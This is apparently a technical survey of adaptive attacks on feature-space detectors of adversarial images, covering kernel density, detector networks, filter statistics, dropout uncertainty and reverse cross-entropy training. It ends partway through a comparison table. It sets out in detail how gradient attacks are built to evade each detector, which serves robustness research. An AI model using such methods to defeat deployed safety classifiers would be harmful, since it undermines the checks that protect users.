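# Adaptive attacks on feature-space detectors of adversarial inputs

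## Adversarial inputs, feature-space detectors and attackers who know the detector

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In image classification, the setting of most of this research, the change is often too small for a person to notice. A feature-space detector is meant to catch such inputs by comparing the numbers a neural network computes internally for an input with those it computes for ordinary inputs. It rejects the input if they differ too much. Researchers still propose such detectors. *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for carrying a detector over from one network to another, is based on the observation that hidden layers contain signs of an attack beyond those in the network's confidence in its answer. Detection is harder against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence to fool both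 the classifier and the detector.

### The classifier and its adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values $x$ and returns one of several labels. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes such as truck and aeroplane, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $x$ holds 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network passes them through a chain of layers. In the plain design that Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe, layer $i$ multiplies the output of the previous layer by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned vector, and replaces negative results with zero (the "ReLU" operation):

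$$F^i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(A^i \cdot F^{i-1}(x) + b^i)$$

The outputs of a hidden layer are called the features, or activations, of the input. The last layer outputs the logits $Z(x)$, one raw score per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier's answer $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability.

The attacker replaces $x$ with $x'$ and has to keep the change within a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. The change is commonly measured in one of two norms. The $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget in this norm lets the attacker change every value by up to $\epsilon$. A frequent choice for CIFAR-10 is an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. Changing all 3,072 values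 by that amount moves the image by an $L_2$ distance of about 1.7. A much smaller change is usually enough to fool an undefended network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports an attack that got every CIFAR-10 image tried classified as a wrong class picked at random, with an average $L_2$ change of 0.33. This is a targeted attack because it aims at a chosen wrong class $t$, whereas an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class.

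### Rejecting instead of correcting

The obvious remedy is a classifier that labels adversarial examples correctly. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner wrote that no defence had yet managed it, and that this failure was why researchers had turned to detecting such inputs and throwing them away. Detection looked like the easier job. A classifier has to recover the true class from a tampered image, while a detector only has to notice the tampering. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, disputes that intuition, but he also gives the cleanest definition of what a detector should achieve. Let the defended classifier $f$ return either a label or the symbol $\bot$, meaning "rejected". It is robust on an image $x$ with true label $y$ if

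$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \in \{y, \bot\} \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ within distance } \epsilon \text{ of } x.$$

Without the condition on the clean image, a detector that rejected everything would score perfectly.

Every feature-space detector relies on some version of the assumption that adversarial inputs produce features in regions where those of ordinary inputs rarely fall. Natural images occupy only a thin, curved part of the space of all possible pixel values, called a low-dimensional "manifold". In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) argued that a perturbation must push an image off that manifold if it changes the network's answer without changing what the picture shows. The manifold is badly tangled in raw pixels, but deeper layers of a network straighten it out, so features give a better measure of how far an input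 lies from the ordinary members of the class the network has assigned to it.

Feature-space detectors assume that adversarial examples have unusual features, but the geometry that Feinman and colleagues drew to illustrate this assumption already includes cases where it may fail. If an adversarial example has crossed the decision boundary but remains far from the ordinary images of its new class, a distance measure will detect it. If it lies in a pocket close to those images, or where the boundary and both classes are near one another, distance may reveal very little. Earlier, *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2015) had shown that a small perturbation can make the features of one image mimic those of a different image. Unusual features might therefore be a property of adversarial examples in general, or only of those produced by attacks that were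 not designed to avoid them.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input $x$ a score $D(x)$, which is higher for more suspicious inputs, and rejects inputs that score above a threshold $\tau$. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it rejects, and the detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it rejects. A detection rate is meaningful only alongside the false positive rate at the same threshold.

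In a simple example, five ordinary images have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and four adversarial examples have scores of 3.5, 5, 6 and 8. A detector that rejects scores above 4.5 rejects one ordinary image, a false positive rate of 20%, and three adversarial examples, a detection rate of 75%. Raising the threshold to 7 eliminates the false positive but reduces the detection rate to 25%.

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random ordinary one. The example has 20 such pairs, and the adversarial input scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 80%. Random guessing gives 50%. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector tends to rate adversarial inputs as more ordinary than ordinary ones. Bryniarski, Hingun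 and colleagues (2021) reduced the AUROC of four published detectors to below 50% in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*.

AUROC can make a detector look better than it is, because it averages over thresholds that nobody could use in practice, such as one that rejects half of all clean inputs. Many papers therefore fix the false positive rate at 5%. The detection rate can also mislead, because it counts an input that evades the detector as a miss even if the input fails to fool the classifier and so does no harm. To account for this, Bryniarski and colleagues report SR@5, the share of targeted attacks that both reach the chosen wrong class and evade the detector when the false positive rate is 5%. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of the attacks reached the chosen class and the detector caught none of those, or that all of them reached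 it and the detector caught 6%.

### What the attacker knows

Following earlier work by Biggio and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers in their 2017 paper.

- A **zero-knowledge** attacker does not know that a detector is present and attacks the bare classifier. The result is an oblivious attack.
- A **perfect-knowledge** attacker knows the parameters of both classifier and detector and tries to evade both. Most later papers call this the white-box setting.
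- A **limited-knowledge** attacker knows which kind of detector is in place and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

The limited-knowledge attacker collects a separate training set of similar size and quality, trains a substitute copy of the defence on it, runs a white-box attack on the copy, and sends the resulting images to the real system. This often works because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image that fools one model tends to fool another trained for the same task.

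Resisting a zero-knowledge attack is the minimum requirement, and Carlini and Wagner think any detector should meet it easily. If a detector fails this test, there is no need to try stronger attacks. If it resists a perfect-knowledge attack, it will also resist a limited-knowledge one. The limited-knowledge test is therefore informative only for detectors that resist the zero-knowledge attack but not the perfect-knowledge one.

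One reason to give the attacker all of the detector's parameters is that an attacker without them can train a substitute model, so keeping them secret protects the detector less than one would hope. The white-box setting does have a limit. When a defence makes random choices at test time, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, let the attacker know the distribution of those choices but not their outcome.

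### Two ways to search

Both standard attacks use gradients. To train a network, an engineer computes how a loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) changes with small changes in the weights. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with small changes in the pixel values. One backward pass through the network computes this for all 3,072 values.

Projected gradient descent works within a fixed budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for it as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. For an untargeted attack with an $L_\infty$ budget the steps are these:

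1. Start from a random point no further than $\epsilon$ from the original image $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss $L$ for the true label $y$ at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Clip: if a value has drifted more than $\epsilon$ from its original, or out of the valid range for a pixel, set it back to the limit.
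5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically hundreds or thousands of times, and then try again from other random starting points.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the clipping,

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^k, y)\right)\right).$$

On the 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel value that starts at 100 and whose gradient stays positive reaches 108 after four steps and stays there. With an $L_2$ budget, the attacker scales each gradient to a fixed length and, whenever the whole perturbation grows longer than $\epsilon$, shrinks it back to length $\epsilon$. A targeted attack decreases the loss for the wrong class $t$ instead of increasing the loss for the true class.

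Such a search can get stuck at a local maximum. To see how much that matters, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no other method limited to gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from plain classifiers, though, and adding a detector changes the loss surface being searched.

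The attack from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right).$$

The inner difference is the logit margin, the score of the strongest rival class minus the score of the target class. If the strongest rival has a logit of 7 and the target has 4, the margin is 3. The margin turns negative once the target overtakes the rival. The confidence parameter $\kappa$ (kappa) sets how far the target must lead before the loss stops falling. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss stops falling when the two classes are level, which yields a low-confidence adversarial example at the decision boundary. With $\kappa = 10$, the loss keeps falling until the target leads by 10. The resulting high-confidence adversarial example needs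 a larger perturbation but is more likely to transfer to another model.

The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, leaving the image unchanged minimises the objective. If it is too large, the search quickly reaches the wrong class but does little to limit the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest $c$ for which the attack still succeeds, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. A change of variable, $x' = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$, keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1 without clipping. At the end they round each value to a valid brightness level, because rounding alone can undo an attack with perturbations this small.

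The attack depends on using logits rather than probabilities. For a loss computed from the probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the clean image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search was therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large near the adversarial example. A badly scaled detector score causes the same problem when it is used in an attack, and can make a detector look strong only because the search failed.

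### Adding the detector to the search

Against a defended classifier the attacker needs an input that meets every condition at once:

$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon, \qquad C(x') = t, \qquad D(x') \le \tau.$$

An untargeted attack replaces the middle condition with $C(x') \neq y$. Without the detector, as Bryniarski and colleagues explain, projected gradient descent has a convenient division of labour: clipping enforces the budget, and the gradient steps take care of the class. The detector condition is as complicated a function of the pixels as the class condition, and clipping cannot enforce either. The usual way out is to add the two up and minimise

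$$L(x', t) + \lambda \cdot D(x')$$

inside the budget, with a weight $\lambda$ that the attacker must choose. Too little weight and the detector catches the result; too much and the search produces an inconspicuous image that achieves nothing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) shows how steep the trade can be. Its attack is an unusual one, which changes an image a great deal while the label has to stay the same, and it adds a detector's distance score to the loss in just this way. Small weights were enough to evade the detector at no cost. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the attack's success had dropped to 77%, and at $\lambda = 1$ to about 11%.

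Instead of using a weighted sum, an attacker can treat rejection as an extra class. Carlini and Wagner do this when the detector is a second network whose output $Z_D(x)$ is positive for inputs it rejects. They give the extra class the logit $(Z_D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j Z(x)_j$, which exceeds all the others exactly when the detector would reject (provided the largest ordinary logit is positive). An ordinary targeted attack on the combined network then searches for an input that is classified as the target and accepted by the detector. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) ask that any attack loss be consistent, meaning that a better value of the loss always corresponds to a stronger attack. If the loss is inconsistent, even a perfect optimiser can produce an input that fails as an attack.

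A simple count of constraints suggests that requiring an attacker to evade the detector as well adds very little protection. On CIFAR-10, a targeted attack has to satisfy nine inequalities, one for each rival logit, and the detector adds a tenth. The attacker has 3,072 values to adjust. A large input can let an attacker satisfy many conditions at once. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) found a single perturbation that, when added to 160 different 224 × 224 images, sent each to its own randomly assigned class, though this required changes well above the usual limit of 8/255. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) let the attacker alter only a random subset of the pixel values. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, success depended on $\epsilon$ multiplied by the fraction of values left free, and it fell sharply only when that fraction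 dropped below about a tenth. By that rule, losing one dimension out of 3,072 is equivalent to reducing $\epsilon$ by less than a thousandth.

But the dimension a detector removes is not random. A detector that had access to the true label and rejected every input the classifier got wrong would add only one inequality, yet it would leave the attacker with no solution. Real detectors lack that access, but they can still work against the attack in a similar way. Bryniarski and colleagues report that the gradients of the classifier and detector often point in nearly opposite directions, so that each step towards the wrong class makes the input easier to detect.

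An attacker also has fewer independent directions to work with than the number of pixels suggests. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations would each fool a network on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. They found about 44 on average for a fully connected network and 15 for a convolutional one. Their lemma explains why the numbers are so low. Suppose the loss is roughly linear near the image, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the increase in loss from a full-length step along the gradient is enough to cause an error. Then at most $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular steps of that length can each cause an error. The limit is 100 directions if a tenth of the increase is enough and 4 if half is needed, regardless of the number of pixels.

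Adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in a network's training so that it learns to classify them correctly, reduces that slack. When Athalye and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that Mądry's group had trained this way, using an $L_\infty$ perturbation limit of 0.031, it still classified 47% of the test images correctly. The attackers could change all 3,072 input values and had no detector to evade. The method remains the exception among defences, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in practice, while noting that it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on clean images.

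A failed attack does not prove that a defence is safe either. Under gradient masking, adversarial examples exist within the budget, but the attack fails to find them because the defence's gradients do not lead the search to them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven appeared strong because of this effect. Using attacks designed to circumvent it, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

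## Kernel density and activation statistics: the attacks of 2017

Carlini and Wagner collected ten detectors that seven papers had proposed within about a year, and wrote new attacks to evade them. Some of the detectors use only the pixels. Others compute a score from hidden layers, using a density estimate, a second network or summary statistics. Still others measure how much the classifier's output varies when hidden units are dropped at random. Seven detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them, and a detector's weak result may partly reflect the rebuilding. Their own code is public, on a page called *Breaking Neural Network Detection Schemes*.

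### Density in the last hidden layer

The first detector of Feinman and colleagues measures how closely training images of the predicted class surround the input in feature space. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of the last hidden layer, $t$ the class that the network assigns to $x$, and $X_t$ the training images with label $t$. The density is

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

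and the detector rejects $x$ if $K(x)$ is below a threshold. A training image with the same features as $x$ adds 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets what counts as distant. If it is too small, the density has a spike at each training image and gaps in between; if it is too large, it smooths away the shape of the class.

Suppose a class has two training images. An input at distances $\sigma$ and $2\sigma$ from them has a density of $(e^{-1} + e^{-4})/2$, or about 0.19. A second input, at distances $3\sigma$ and $4\sigma$, has a density of about 0.00006. The suspicion score is the negative logarithm of the density, $-\log K(x)$, which is 1.6 for the first input and 9.7 for the second.

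The detector compares an image with the class the network predicts, so if an attack turns a truck into a "frog", the image is compared with frogs. Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through an iterative attack and plotted their densities under the true class and the wrong class. The first fell, the second rose, and the curves usually crossed near the step at which the label changed. They expected an adversarial example to move towards the wrong class without quite reaching it. To cover inputs that do get very close, they added a second detector based on dropout.

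Feinman et al. tested kernel density and dropout uncertainty against four attacks, and included images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations among the inputs that the detector should accept. A logistic regression on the two scores, trained on examples of the same four attacks, reached an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, density fell for 92.4% of the images perturbed with one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks.

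Carlini and Wagner got the opposite result on CIFAR-10 with an attack that was also oblivious to the detector. For each test image, they found the closest adversarial example and compared its density with the original's. The adversarial example had the higher density in 80% of cases, so no threshold could make the detector useful. Feinman and colleagues had used the version of the attack that changes few pixels by large amounts, and their perturbations had an average $L_2$ length of 2.70. The closest adversarial examples on Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network were only 0.169 away, about a sixteenth of that. Feinman and colleagues' classifier was also less accurate, at 82.6% compared with 91.5% for Carlini and Wagner's. The drop in density that Feinman and colleagues saw may have been due at least partly to the size of their perturbations.

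### The attack on the density score

On MNIST the density detector did catch the oblivious attack, so Carlini and Wagner added a term for it to their usual objective:

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \left(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\right), \qquad \ell_2(x') = \max\left(-\log K(x') - \eta,\ 0\right).$$

They set $\eta$ to the median of $-\log K$ over the training set. (They write this constant as $\epsilon$, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget.) The added loss therefore reaches zero only when the adversarial example lies in a denser region than half the training images. In the example above, if the median were 2, the input with a score of 9.7 would incur an added loss of 7.7. Zero added loss is a stricter goal than evasion requires, since a detector with a 5% false positive rate accepts all but the lowest 5% of ordinary densities.

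The logarithm gives the search a useful gradient even when the features are far from the training data. With a single training image at distance $d$, $-\log K$ is $d^2/\sigma^2$, whose slope grows with distance. $K$ is about $10^{-11}$ at a distance of $5\sigma$ and almost flat, so an attacker who put the raw density into the loss would get practically no gradient from it and could easily mistake the failed search for evidence of a strong detector.

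The attack runs in two phases:

1. Solve the original problem without $\ell_2$. The result fools the classifier, but the detector typically catches it.
2. Start from that image and minimise the full objective until the density is high enough.

Splitting the attack into phases allows a different constant $c$ in each. To save time in the inner loop, Carlini and Wagner at first summed over only a random sample of 100 training images, less than 5% of the total.

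The attack produced MNIST images that evaded the detector, but they were more distorted than those needed to fool an unprotected network. The mean $L_2$ distance from the original image rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which people can begin to notice the tampering. The attack succeeded with the same distortion even when the defender computed densities from 95% of the training data and the attacker had only the remaining 5%.

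Carlini and Wagner explain the difference between the datasets by noting that the density detector is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features. Earlier work had found that a similar classifier, which weights training images by the same kernel, resists adversarial examples on MNIST. By this account, attacks on MNIST need extra distortion because simple distances already separate handwritten digits well, so the result would be weak evidence about how the detector performs on photographs.

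### A second network on the hidden layers

A detector can also learn from examples to recognise unusual features. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small convolutional network to an intermediate layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They generated an adversarial version of every training image, froze the classifier's weights, and trained the attached network to tell the adversarial images from the originals. On an equal mix of clean and adversarial test images, it was correct more than 90% of the time for every attack that had cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%. It also recognised some attacks it had not been trained on, mostly ones similar to or weaker than those used in training.

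Metzen and colleagues then attacked their own detector. At each step their "dynamic adversary" moved the image partly in the direction that raises the classifier's loss and partly in the direction that makes the detector's output more innocent:

$$(1-w) \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\mathrm{class}}) + w \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\mathrm{det}}).$$

With a weight $w$ of 0.3 or 0.4, the detector's accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. Training the detector against this adversary, with a new weight drawn at random each time, kept its accuracy above 70% for every weight tested. But the attack could change each pixel value by only one brightness level out of 255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and 70% is only modestly better than guessing.

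When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the original detector, it caught 99% of the examples from two simple attacks. The best version caught 81% of the examples from their own attack, which was also not designed to evade the detector, and rejected 28% of clean images. They found the detector very hard to train and sensitive to its settings, so a more skilful builder might have done better.

For the adaptive attack, Carlini and Wagner used the combined network introduced earlier, whose output they call $G$. It treats rejection as an extra class with the score $(Z_D(x)+1) \cdot \max_j Z(x)_j$, where $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's logit. If the largest ordinary logit is 8, a detector logit of 0.25 gives the extra class a score of 10 and the input is rejected, while a detector logit of −0.5 gives it a score of 4 and the input is accepted. Grosse and colleagues had already proposed an extra class as a defence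 in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017). Alongside a statistical test for whole sets of inputs, they suggested retraining the classifier with an additional output reserved for adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner instead add the class by combining two networks that are already trained.

This construction removes the need to choose a weight. The attack's loss is the score of the strongest rival minus the score of the target class. While the strongest rival is another ordinary class, the gradient depends only on the classifier. Once the target leads the ordinary classes and only the extra class scores higher, the loss equals $Z_D(x) \cdot Z(x)_t$, and lowering it pushes the detector's logit towards zero and below. The multiplication also keeps the extra score on the same scale as the other logits, so a single constant $c$ can suit the whole search.

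The combined attack completely defeated the detector of Metzen and colleagues. Mean distortion rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, and the images remained indistinguishable from the originals. A distortion of 0.227 spread evenly over all 3,072 values changes each by about one brightness level. Carlini and Wagner attacked the ordinarily trained version of the detector, though, so their result does not cover the version hardened against the dynamic adversary.

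Detectors that take the image itself as input did no better. Retraining with an extra class caught 98.5% of oblivious attacks on MNIST, but a direct attack on the retrained network succeeded every time with only 10% more distortion. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of defence had to reject 40% of clean images to catch 70% of oblivious attacks. Carlini and Wagner concluded that using a second network as a detector was the least effective of all the schemes they tried. They found this unsurprising because, if adversarial examples can fool one network, they can also fool a second.

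### Principal components and filter statistics

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, used simpler statistics. They began by applying principal component analysis to a late layer of VGG-16, a network for ImageNet photographs. This method rotates the axes of a dataset so that the first points in the direction of greatest variance and each later one in the direction of greatest remaining variance. The adversarial examples lay among the ordinary images on the first two axes, but some were five or ten standard deviations from the mean on the last thousand or so, where ordinary images vary least.

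A detector trained on these last components separated adversarial images from normal ones with more than 99% accuracy. Li and Li abandoned it because the last components contribute almost nothing to the network's output. An attacker who knew about the detector could therefore remove the traces of the attack from these components, and the network would still misclassify the image.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector applied principal component analysis to the pixels, and Carlini and Wagner found that it relied on an artifact of MNIST. Adversarial examples on MNIST had far more weight on the last components than clean digits did. But those components consist almost entirely of border pixels, which are nearly always zero because MNIST's makers centred smaller images on a 28 × 28 grid. The last 74 components account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. An ordinary attack is detectable because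 it makes some border pixels slightly positive, but an attacker can evade the detector by restricting the changes to the leading components. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference between adversarial and clean images disappeared.

Li and Li's final detector used the convolutional layers. A convolutional filter slides over the image and produces one number per position. Li and Li treated these numbers as a sample from a distribution and recorded their minimum, maximum and quartiles, along with the average size of the principal component coefficients. A chain of linear classifiers, one per layer, then classified the image. An image left the chain as soon as one stage classified it as ordinary; otherwise it went on to the next stage. The detector was 83% accurate with AlexNet, an older network, and 91% accurate with VGG-16.

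Carlini and Wagner tested the cascade on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using only an oblivious attack. After training on examples from that attack, the first stage caught 62% of adversarial images on MNIST at a false positive rate of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 40%. They put the false positive rate of the whole cascade at 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

The last two figures, 92% and 98%, do not describe the detector that Li and Li built, because the two papers describe opposite rules. Carlini and Wagner's cascade rejects an image if any stage rejects it, whereas Li and Li's accepts an image as soon as any stage accepts it. If five stages each reject 40% of the clean images reaching them, the cascade rejects 92% of clean images under Carlini and Wagner's rule ($1 - 0.6^5$) but only 1% under Li and Li's ($0.4^5$). However, under Li and Li's rule an adversarial example gets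 through if it fools a single stage, so a cascade whose first stage catches 62% of adversarial examples can catch at most 62% overall. The detector looks weak under either rule.

Li and Li also argued that attackers could not use gradients against their statistics, because the statistics are not differentiable. However, a maximum or a percentile is just one of the values in the map, or a mix of two neighbouring ones, so it has the gradient of that value or mix, except where values tie. Attackers can also use the gradient of the linear score behind each stage's yes-or-no decision, although the decision itself has no useful gradient.

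In the same paper, Li and Li also proposed blurring images, a defense that took little work to adapt to. They found that averaging each 3 × 3 block of pixels restored the correct answer for many adversarial examples, and Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it undid 80% of their low-confidence ones. Because averaging is a convolution, Carlini and Wagner could treat the blur as an extra first layer of the network and attack the longer network, which required no extra distortion.

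### Dropout uncertainty and the choice of loss

Feinman and colleagues' second detector was the hardest of the ten to evade. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of hidden units at each step. If the units keep dropping out at test time, the same image produces slightly different probabilities on every pass. The detector runs the network $T$ times, obtains the probability vectors $F_1(x), \dots, F_T(x)$, and computes their total variance:

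$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=1}^{T} \|F_r(x)\|^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=1}^{T} F_r(x)\right\|^2.$$

If every pass gives the same class a probability of 1, $U$ is 0. If half the passes give one class a probability of 1 and the other half give another class a probability of 1, $U$ is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The detector rejects inputs for which $U$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, on the assumption that the random changes don't alter the network's prediction for an ordinary image but may alter its prediction for an adversarial one.

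With 30 passes, the detector caught 75% of Carlini and Wagner's oblivious examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Their first adaptive attack reused the function $G$, with $(1 + U(x) - \tau) \cdot \max_j Z(x)_j$ as the score of the extra class. This is formally correct, since the extra class has the highest score exactly when the detector would reject, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting examples. If the evaluation had ended there, the defence would have appeared to offer real resistance to a white-box attacker.

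The search rarely succeeded because of its loss function. $U$ depends on probabilities rather than logits, so no single value of the constant $c$ worked throughout the search.

Carlini and Wagner then removed the detector's score from the loss altogether. They fixed $K$ random dropout patterns, which gives $K$ deterministic networks with logits $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$, and added up the ordinary attack loss over all of them:

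$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x').$$

If every sampled network assigns an image to the target class, networks with new dropout patterns very probably will too, and the variance is then likely to be small. The loss also suits the search because each term stops falling once its network scores the target above the other classes by the required margin. The gradient therefore comes only from the networks that have not reached that margin.

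This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Mean distortion rose to 3.68 on MNIST, near the level that people can see. On CIFAR-10 it rose to 1.1, about five times the baseline, which Carlini and Wagner still considered imperceptible. An example that must fool many random versions of a network is about as hard to find as one that transfers to a network the attacker has never seen. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only defence in the study that they had not completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

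Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, examined why a related measure, mutual information, seemed to work better. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions from single passes, so it isolates the disagreement between passes. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, later checked the code for the experiments on photographs of cats and dogs and found several errors, including an attack that applied the softmax function twice and a mistake in cropping the noisy images. After they corrected the errors, the detector did no better than chance.

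Feng and colleagues also ran their own two-stage attack on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, using 40 steps to fool the classifier and another 40 to lower the uncertainty. To score the detector, they mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, rejected the most uncertain ones, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A random detector scores 50%, a perfect one 87.5% and the worst possible one 12.5%. For a dropout network, the score was 77% against a single-step attack and 19.7% against the two-stage attack.

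The first 40 steps would almost have been enough, since attacking the classifier alone, without regard for uncertainty, already brought the score down to 22.9%. Dropout had caught 95% of oblivious examples in Carlini and Wagner's test because their attack looked for the closest adversarial example, which lies at the decision boundary, where random versions of a network are likely to disagree. Feng and colleagues' attack instead uses its whole budget and pushes the image well into the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues had found a similar result when they let an iterative attack on CIFAR-10 run far past the boundary. Uncertainty rose above that of the original image in only 4% of cases, but density fell in 98.8%, which is why the two scores had seemed to complement each other.

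Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the averaged prediction rather than the average of the losses, which appears to conflict with Carlini and Wagner's loss. If two sampled networks give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.000001, their average loss is about 7, which suggests that the attack succeeded, but the averaged prediction still gives the true class 45%. The large loss on the second network hides the attack's failure on the first. Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids this problem because it minimises a target-class loss that, for each network, stops decreasing once that network is fooled, and because it needs the networks to agree anyway.

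### Retraining the classifier to suit the detector

All of these detectors score the features that an ordinary classifier produces. Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, kept the density score of Feinman and colleagues but changed the classifier. They wanted ordinary images to occupy a region of feature space so thin that an attacker would struggle to reach it.

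Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy $-\log F(x)_y$, which rewards a high probability for the true class $y$ and is indifferent to how the other classes share the rest. Pang and colleagues minimise the reverse cross-entropy

$$-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i \neq y} \log F(x)_i,$$

where $L$ is the number of classes. The loss is lowest when the true class has a probability of zero and all the wrong classes have equal probabilities. The result is a classifier that ranks the true class last. At test time they reverse the sign of every logit, which puts the true class first and leaves the wrong classes level with one another.

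The wrong classes matter because the last layer computes the logits as a linear function of the features. With ten classes, making the nine wrong logits equal imposes eight linear equations on the features, so the ordinary images of each class gather around a set with eight fewer dimensions. An adversarial example has to cross the boundary and also land close to the set for its new class. Pang and colleagues prove that if the training error is $\alpha$ and there are $L$ classes, the probabilities of any two wrong classes differ by at most $2\alpha^2(L-1)^2$. For ten classes and an error of 0.001, that is about 0.00016. Under ordinary training, the bound shrinks only in proportion to $\alpha$.

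The change barely affected accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, where the error rate of a 32-layer network went from 7.13% to 7.02%. It also made the density score better at detecting oblivious attacks. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 75.4% to 91.8% for high-confidence examples and from 95.3% to 98.2% for low-confidence ones. The 95.3% baseline is surprising because Carlini and Wagner had found density useless against low-confidence examples on the same dataset. The networks differed and the kernel bandwidths may have too, so the score's usefulness seems to depend heavily on such choices.

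Pang and colleagues then ran Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attack, using the same added loss and aiming for the same median density. With ordinary training, almost every adversarial example reached the median. With reverse cross-entropy, 77% of the examples on MNIST fell short of it, but only 12% of those on CIFAR-10 did. The detector would catch even fewer in practice, because a threshold at the median would also reject about half of all ordinary images.

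The distortion also rose, and Pang and colleagues argue that the noise became visible, so that the results no longer counted as adversarial examples. They measure distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value in brightness levels, from 0 to 255. Converting Carlini and Wagner's figures to that unit allows a rough comparison:

| Images | Detector under attack | Attack by | Change per value |
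|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | Carlini and Wagner | 18.7 |
| MNIST | density | Carlini and Wagner | 34.7 |
| MNIST | dropout uncertainty | Carlini and Wagner | 33.5 |
| MNIST | density, ordinary training | Pang and colleagues | 17.1 |
| MNIST | density, reverse cross-entropy | Pang and colleagues | 31.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | Carlini and Wagner | 0.8 |
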